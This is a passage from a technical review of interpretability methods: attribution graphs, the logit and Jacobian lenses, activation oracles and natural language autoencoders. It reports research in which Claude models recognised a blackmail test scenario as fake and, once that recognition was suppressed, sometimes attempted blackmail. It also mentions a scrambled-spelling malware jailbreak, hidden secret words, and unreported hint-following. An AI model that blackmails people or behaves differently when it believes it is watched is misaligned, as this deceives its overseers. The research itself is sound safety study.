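Grouping features can restore a concept that the dictionary has split among them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features in larger transcoders were even narrower. Describing a step that makes the model output "during" therefore requires referring to a group of features.

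But the features in a group can have less in common than its label implies. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" supernode included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues kept it because it shared the aspect that mattered for that prompt. The diagrams also leave out some features. Some are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Others would complicate the explanation. In the Dallas example, one late feature makes "Austin" less likely when it is the obvious next word, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.

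No fixed rule determines the groups. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, promote similar words, or have similar connections. They want the members of a group to reinforce one another and push later nodes in the same direction, but they don't measure how coherent the groups are. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour a finished supernode diagram accounts for. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the abstractions people add to make a model readable can look like the model's own concepts. That risk applies here, because the California swap shows that the Texas group as a whole carries information about the state, but not that the network treats those features as one unit.

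Making a circuit small enough to follow also reduces how much of the model's behaviour it preserves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes circuits that Samuel Marks and colleagues built from SAE features for subject-verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour. The circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone preserves the full behaviour.

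Attribution graphs have two scores, completeness and replacement. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features rather than error nodes. Replacement is stricter, because a path from the prompt to the answer counts only if it avoids error nodes entirely. One of the example graphs for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. For another prompt, pruning a graph from 137 nodes to 27 reduced its completeness from 0.83 to 0.58.

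### What the graph leaves out

These scores help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes have effects but no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. Enough of the graph usually remains to be useful. But when a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on strange prompts like this one, which are also the prompts a safety researcher would most like to have explained.

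Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the probable reason the model attended to it, which is that "Aunt" came just before it. Researchers had already described this simple mechanism in much smaller models. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to the correct option but doesn't show how the model determined which option was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs.

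Sometimes an explanation depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that features for well-known people suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works if the researcher already suspects what to compare, but it gives up some of the advantage of starting without a hypothesis.

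Each graph covers a single prompt. The Dallas graph can't show that Haiku finds other capitals in the same way, and a graph for another city may contain different features that do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe the connections between features independently of any prompt. Many of the strongest connections were meaningless, since two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. The approach worked much better on a narrow task, where they kept only features that were active on two-digit addition problems and most connections made sense. Features for a sum ending in 5, for example, received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

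### Whose mechanism does the graph describe?

An attribution graph is made entirely of transcoder features, and the transcoder isn't part of Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises this objection using the Dallas case. The graph directly explains this substitute, and it applies to the original only if the two work in the same way. Researchers train the substitute to match the original's outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Ameisen and colleagues agree that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute the outputs differently.

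The usual reply is that the researchers test the interventions in the original model. Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", and a graph that misdescribed Haiku would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld accept this and call the Dallas case the best available standard. But they think it only reduces the problem, because the features the researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

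The reply is stronger for some effects than for others. In these experiments, the researchers keep attention fixed and set the MLP outputs over a range of layers to precomputed values, so a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost guaranteed to match the graph. The fall in Texas's activation when Dallas is inhibited is therefore weak evidence. The change in Haiku's answer is much better evidence, because it depends on later layers that the researchers left free to respond.

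Another worry is that researchers often have to set features to negative values rather than zero, or activate new ones well beyond their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Interventions this strong might change the answer whichever features they target. But Birardi and Paulo found that the choice of features matters, at least in the Gemma model they tested. When they swapped between all pairs of the 50 U.S. states, their labelled groups produced the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random groups with the same number of features in each layer.

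More general measurements gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity fell with each further layer.

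In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open transcoders and found features that read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron in the original MLP. In late layers, these often made up around half of all feature activations. The other features varied more from one training run to the next and fitted the MLP's own computation less well. A graph built from these other features could therefore look different if someone retrained the transcoder, even though the model hadn't changed.

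The neurons also made a better replacement model than the transcoders by one important measure, how closely its predictions matched the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for their output. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately and were much better at representing very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. These graphs used a separate transcoder for each layer, so the results may not apply fully to the cross-layer transcoder for Haiku.

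The objection is strongest against the details of a graph, especially in early layers, where few features match neurons. It is weaker against the claim that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step toward the capital, because groups of neurons in a Llama model, which involve no transcoder, show the same step.

### Automating the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours. This became a bottleneck once tools for making the graphs were public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes graphs for popular open models, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar directions or connections, but found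 that no method could produce all the groups they needed.

Patel and colleagues used the simplest approach they could think of, in which a language model describes each feature from example texts, sorts the descriptions into named groups, and tidies the result. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about U.S. states and half about countries. Amplifying that group made the right answer more likely, and suppressing it made the right answer less likely.

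They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Another language model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It picked correctly 81% of the time for automatic groups and 67% of the time for human groups of about the same size. On a similar test with texts, the two did equally well. Groups score well on these tests when their members have similar descriptions, which is not quite the same as having the same role in the circuit. The method doesn't use the connections between features, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

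Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules instead. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes a few related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where in these sentences each feature is most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into the Texas group, while one that peaks on small words just before "capital" goes into "say capital". The rules put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups.

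A human annotator had used only 21 features in five groups for the same prompt. Birardi and Paulo tested both groupings by trying to turn the other 49 states' answers into "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Two quite different groupings can pass the same intervention test, so passing it doesn't show that an analyst has grouped the features correctly.

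On other subjects, the rules did slightly better for books but much worse for products and paintings:

| Task | Swaps that worked with labelled groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

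These figures are somewhat inflated because a swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. But the random groups had the same advantage, so the gap between the columns is still informative. Without human groupings for the last three tasks, it is hard to know whether the rules, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures.

Both methods still begin with the graph of one prompt. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons over a whole set of prompts. For each neuron, the researchers record which input words activate it and which possible next words it makes more or less likely. Neurons that are similar in both respects go into the same cluster, and language models write and score labels for the clusters. With capital-city questions on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 64 clusters was labeled "Dallas Texas". Setting this cluster to zero reduced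 the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When the researchers removed a cluster related to capital cities, the model answered "Texas".

Arora and colleagues then used the method on a question whose answer they didn't already know. In one prompt, an impatient user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. They traced more than 150 variations of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. One cluster of 13 neurons, active on the word "pills", seemed to make the model's answers safer. Setting its activations to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although it also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent. Doubling the activations of a cluster that responded to "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%.

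This removes some of the analyst's freedom, but the researchers still chose the number of clusters by hand, which determines how finely the explanation divides the circuit. *Circuit Oracle* gives the graph to an AI agent, which answers questions about it in ordinary language. On three safety-related tasks, including finding knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, the agent matched or outperformed specialised methods that didn't use the graph.

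## Translating activations into single words

The labels for features and circuits have so far come from people, or from language models that read example texts. A transformer's own vocabulary can also supply labels. The model's last step converts its final vector into scores for possible next tokens, and researchers can apply the same step to vectors from earlier layers. This gives them a ranked list of words for any activation without training a dictionary or labeling examples.

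### The logit lens

The conversion uses an output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector h after normalisation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens decodes an activation from an intermediate layer as if it were h, the final layer's activation. In late layers this usually gives sensible words, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and few layers remain. But the method assumes that a concept has the same direction at every layer, and training does not enforce this.

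Suppose an early layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), and a later layer adds the first number to the second, so the final vector is (1, 1). If the output row for "spider" is (0, 1), the final score is 1, but the logit lens gives the early vector a score of 0 because that vector contains the information in a direction that the output matrix doesn't read.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The logit lens produced both words in the upper layers, but it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network's depth.

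### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues correct for changes between layers by measuring how a small change in an activation affects the final vector. A change of δ in the activation changes the final vector by approximately Jδ, where J is a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. Each entry is the change in one number of the final vector per unit change in one number of the activation. In the two-number example, J has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the early vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), and applying the output matrix to that gives the correct score of 1.

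A real network isn't linear, so J differs from one prompt to another. The researchers therefore average it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then applies the output matrix as before:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

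Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a word vector for one token at layer ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives that this vector is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the token's score fastest on average.

Averaging over prompts separates what an activation means from what the model happens to do with it on one prompt. Suppose that on a question about how many legs a spider has, a small push raises the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of "eight" by 3. On three other prompts, the same push raises "spider" by 1 and doesn't affect "eight". A lens built only from the question about legs would translate the activation as "eight". The average over all four prompts is 1 for "spider" and 0.75 for "eight", and adding more prompts would shrink the accidental effect further.

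The J-lens also benefits from including later positions. Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to come next, so a lens that measures only effects on the next token can easily miss it. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position were only mildly better than the logit lens in the Anthropic paper's tests.

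### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

An older correction, the tuned lens, also applies a linear map at each layer, but it trains the map to predict the model's final output. On the Mars question, the three lenses gave different readings:

| Lens | Step before the output matrix | Reading on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Fragments, then "Mars" and "red" in upper layers |
| Tuned | A map trained to predict the final output | "red" from 38% of the depth onwards |
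| Jacobian | The averaged derivatives J_ℓ | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens predicts the model's output too well to show reliably what the model has computed so far. If early signals show that the answer will be a colour, it can report the most likely colour before the model has worked out which one is right. Nanda explains the difference in terms of correlation and cause. Regression finds whatever tends to follow an activation, including the results of later computation, while the derivative measures only what a tiny increase in the activation would make the model more likely to say.

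Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. The J-lens recovered these words best on every set, though its advantage over the logit lens was sometimes small. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers regard as a strength. Ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate words.

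### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of word vectors can produce almost any activation. Saying that an activation consists of words therefore requires a stricter definition. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k word vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less.

In a plane with three word vectors and k = 1, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. A point between two rays would be outside it, even though a weighted sum of two word vectors could equal that point. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the two. A search that adds word vectors one at a time finds the component approximately. The resulting decomposition resembles the output of an SAE, except that the vocabulary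 fixes the dictionary and every entry comes with a label.

To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers exchange one for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the word vectors for the old and new concept. They first compute c, the amounts of the two vectors in the activation h, and then

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the two word vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2). Then c is (3, 0.5), σ(c) is (0.5, 3), and the change is (−2.5, 2.5). The new activation is (0.5, 3, 2). The third number stays the same because neither word vector points that way. Real word vectors overlap, so the researchers use a pseudoinverse of V to work out the amounts.

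Some experiments double the change. In this example, doubling it would give (−2, 5.5, 2), which has a negative amount of the old concept and more of the new concept than there originally was of the old one. Success at double strength is therefore weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

### Swapping what the model reports

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

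This is partly true by construction, since the method selects directions that make the model output particular words. To test whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well, the researchers made concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component made up of 16 word vectors and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

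They then repeated the swaps in 14 categories with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping along the J-space component put the target word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure word vectors. This shows that the component's direction is unusually effective. But the component has only 6–7% of the variance, and so about a quarter of the concept vector's length, and the experiment doesn't show how much influence it has at that natural size.

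### Swapping a step in the reasoning

Intermediate steps provide a better test because the model never has to say them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, random swaps within a category produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

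The swap might change the answer directly, if the "spider" vector already contains some of "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it computes the answer.

The researchers also built difference-of-means probes for the intermediates, and split these in the same way as the concept vectors. The J-space component held about 10–15% of a probe's variance. The table shows how often each swap worked in the two experiments:

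| What the researchers swapped | Target word in top five (reports) | Predicted answer came first (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 28% shows that the remainder has some effect on reasoning. But most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the concept's J-space values in later layers, so the remainder apparently works mainly by causing those layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

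Separate steps are clearest in arithmetic. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which number it replaced, which suggests that the swap did not simply push the model towards a particular output.

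### One word, many uses

A variable in a program is useful partly because different operations can read it. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model's words work this way by swapping "France" for another country in questions about several facts. In the example in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency.

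The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the change. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries, but in none of the 48 on numbers at normal strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the word vectors. The J-lens alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so a missing word is poor evidence that the concept is missing.

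### What the model does without the words

The J-space leaves out most of what the network represents. The J-space component of activations accounts for less than 10% of their variance at every measured layer. Only a minority of SAE features align with the J-space, and many of the others track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

Character counting is the most informative example. An earlier study had found that the count lies along a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the J-lens showed hardly any number words. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and number words did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties changed this answer to "65". When asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", and the same swap changed this to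 "S". The swap had no effect on the line breaks, but this is weak evidence that line breaking doesn't rely on number words, because there were hardly any to swap. The better evidence is that the model used the count to break lines when number words were almost absent.

In a similar test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the language as French and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers made the swap only in the tokens of the question, so the model could still pick up the language from the passage. The result supports the idea of a separate route for continuing text, but doesn't show that this route avoids the J-space entirely.

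In a third experiment, the words in the J-lens did not match the properties of the text. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded, although it did respond to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Someone who read only the words would think that the model had mistaken the code for Python and had missed the tense.

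Removing the J-space harmed some tasks much more than others. At each position, over a range of layers, the researchers removed the ten most active word vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

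These results support a two-level description, in which a small set of word-like variables sits above a much larger body of processing. The upper level is useful because the variables have names and changing them has predictable effects, but it doesn't explain how the model computes their values. Nanda makes the same distinction when he says the J-lens finds variables rather than algorithms.

The arithmetic example shows how much the upper level can omit. Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph for the sum with word vectors as its nodes, but most of the influence on the answer passed through the remainder rather than through these nodes. The number 21 appeared already computed, and swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. For the multiplication, the graph contained a node for "doubled" but none for the number 2. Replacing "doubled"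 with "tripled" correctly changed the answer to 70. A person writing out the calculation would probably have listed 2 as a variable, but the model seems to have combined it with the multiplication.

### Where the words appear, and how many fit

The J-lens gives meaningful words only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Sonnet 4.5. Its readings are mostly noise before this band and mostly the next token after it. Within the band, the same word is often the top reading at several neighbouring positions in a row, as one would expect if it reflected an idea rather than a reaction to a single token.

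The boundary at 38% could be an artefact of the lens, since early layers are furthest from the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the boundary without the J-lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% onwards, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, and switched sharply between them. This shows that something changes at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain usable concepts that the lens can't read.

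About 25 word vectors are typically active at once, but they don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of its words were present at any time across the whole band, and one or two in a single layer. When the model read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after it had read only the first few, so together they evidently stood for the category. Readers of a J-lens list should therefore look for a shared theme before treating each word as a separate variable.

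### Unspoken judgements

The J-lens can also label features, because researchers can apply it to any direction in the residual stream. For one SAE feature, it gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Most people would have called this a feature for technical writing, because it fired on passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant. The feature also fired on the blackmail scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues had used to test emotion vectors. Suppressing it there reduced how often the model called the scenario a test from 28 times in 50 to 10. Labels based on what activates a feature can miss a judgement like this, because the judgement isn't written in the text.

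In the same scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. After the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of responses in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials instead of none. Nanda finds the readings persuasive but is more cautious about the intervention. Removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and its earlier text affects what it does next. The blackmail could therefore come from this change in the text rather than in an unspoken belief, though he still expects some real effect.

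### Concepts that aren't single tokens

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name a concept only if the tokenizer has a token for it. For "photosynthesis" it shows at most "phot", and for "blackmail" it shows "black". Butlin, Shiller and colleagues note in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* that the vocabulary is also redundant, with separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". A model might instead have one representation for dogs, another for sheepdogs, and different ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

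Gurnee and colleagues partly solve the problem of longer words with a template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages in which each word would naturally come next. For each word w, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average, and Σ describes how activations vary across all the passages. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. As with a linear probe, the inverse reduces the influence of variation that has nothing to do with the word. With these vectors, the researchers could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, and the model changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose the words. Unlisted phrases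 require methods that describe activations in free text.

Even with a complete vocabulary, the J-lens would give only a list of words. The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show whether the activations represent the statement that spiders have eight legs or the question of whether they do. The J-lens can't show any structure that connects the words, or any concept that people have no word for.

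### Is it really one workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small shared store that makes selected information available to many specialised brain processes. Part of their evidence, drawn from the model's weights, is that MLPs in the middle layers amplify word vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

Butlin and colleagues object that the method may have selected for this, because the J-lens finds directions with a large effect on later words, and such directions will tend to have large effects inside the network too. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. But these representations could become available through many separate mechanisms, in which case there would be no single workspace.

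In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the method favours "coherent" features, which are roughly directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. Inconsistent effects tend to cancel in the average. When they changed a task to make its features more or less coherent, the J-lens output changed as predicted. They say this explains the earlier results without assuming a global workspace.

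The objection is strong against the evidence from amplification but weaker against the reasoning experiments. A preference for influential directions doesn't explain why the same number leads to different answers depending on which step of the sum it replaces. The answers can differ this way only if later layers treat the number as the result of a particular step. This matters more for explaining a network than whether the variables belong to one workspace.

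Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the main developers of the theory, are more favourable to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They see close parallels in the limited capacity and in the division between flexible and routine tasks. They also point out that the brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. Another difference is that their original theory predicts specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.

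Their commentary grew out of exchanges with Anthropic during the study, and some of their requests led to new experiments. They proposed a test that compares a deliberate response with an automatic one. The model read a sentence that implied France, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early layers of the middle band hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. The early representation therefore seems to help the model hold back an answer, a function that the word "France" in a list does not reveal.

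Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Butlin and colleagues claim that these findings settle whether a model has subjective experience.

### Results on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. One result was less clear than in Claude. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so for those prompts it is harder to rule out that the intermediate's vector contained part of the answer.

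Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that could have been prose. Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared soon after. Steering away from the phrase tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that models may represent what they are about to do as well as what they are thinking about. It also shows how much the lens's findings depend on the choice of vocabulary.

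*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. With the J-lens, the correct answer ranked in the thousands in most early layers and reached single digits only in the last. Increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. The rank of the final answer is a poor test of a lens meant to find intermediate steps, and the J-lens was also the worst predictor of the next token in Claude. But on GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse on a second measure, which the post describes as favourable to it. GPT-2 is small and old, and may do little multi-step reasoning for the lens to find. Nobody yet knows how large a model must be for the method to work.

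Similar structure may exist beyond language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so the concepts would be arranged similarly in both.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A reader who commented on his review tested this on a Qwen 2.5 7B model that sometimes followed hints without reporting it. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on new examples, while one based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was too small to meet the standard the commenter had set in advance.

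## Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" for an activation, but it can't produce the statement that connects them. To get whole sentences, researchers train another language model to take in activations as if they were words. Some of these models answer questions about an activation, and others describe it without a question.

### Models that answer questions about activations

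*LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. A model needs examples with correct answers to learn this, but nobody knows what a given activation contains, so *LatentQA* puts known information into the activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, a commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate. It also writes a question and answer about that attribute. The target model reads the prompt, and a second model learns to answer the question from the resulting activations.

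Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a lightly finetuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

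h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the added vector always has the same length as h, whichever layer it came from.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions from *LatentQA* about the instructions an assistant received;
- seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions;
- ordinary text, where the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones whose activations it receives.

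Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had finetuned to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had never been trained on a finetuned model's activations, so it must have used information that finetuning had added to the activations.

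The training labels are still a weakness because they all describe text: what a prompt says, which category it belongs to, or which words surround a token. An oracle can do well by guessing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. They also think that many *LatentQA* questions ask for details the activation may not hold, which teaches the oracle to guess. In their replacement data, a language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. It chooses questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but may be answerable from its activations. The labels still come from text, but the target model wrote that text after the part that supplies the activations. This change alone raised the oracle's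 benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

The questions researchers ask are another source of problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked why a model had answered a request about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question suggests what kind of answer would sound right, and researchers can only ask about what they already suspect.

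### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to produce descriptions without questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. It consists of two modified copies of the target model, and it processes an activation in four steps:

1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
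2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one token's input vector. It writes a text z, made up of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, reads z without seeing h. A learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring ĥ closer to h.

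The loss is the average squared distance over many activations and descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, since it has an input text and a target vector. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because sampling words breaks the chain of derivatives between its weights and the error. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors.

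Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose h and ĥ both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Their squared distance is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.6 from the mean, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67.

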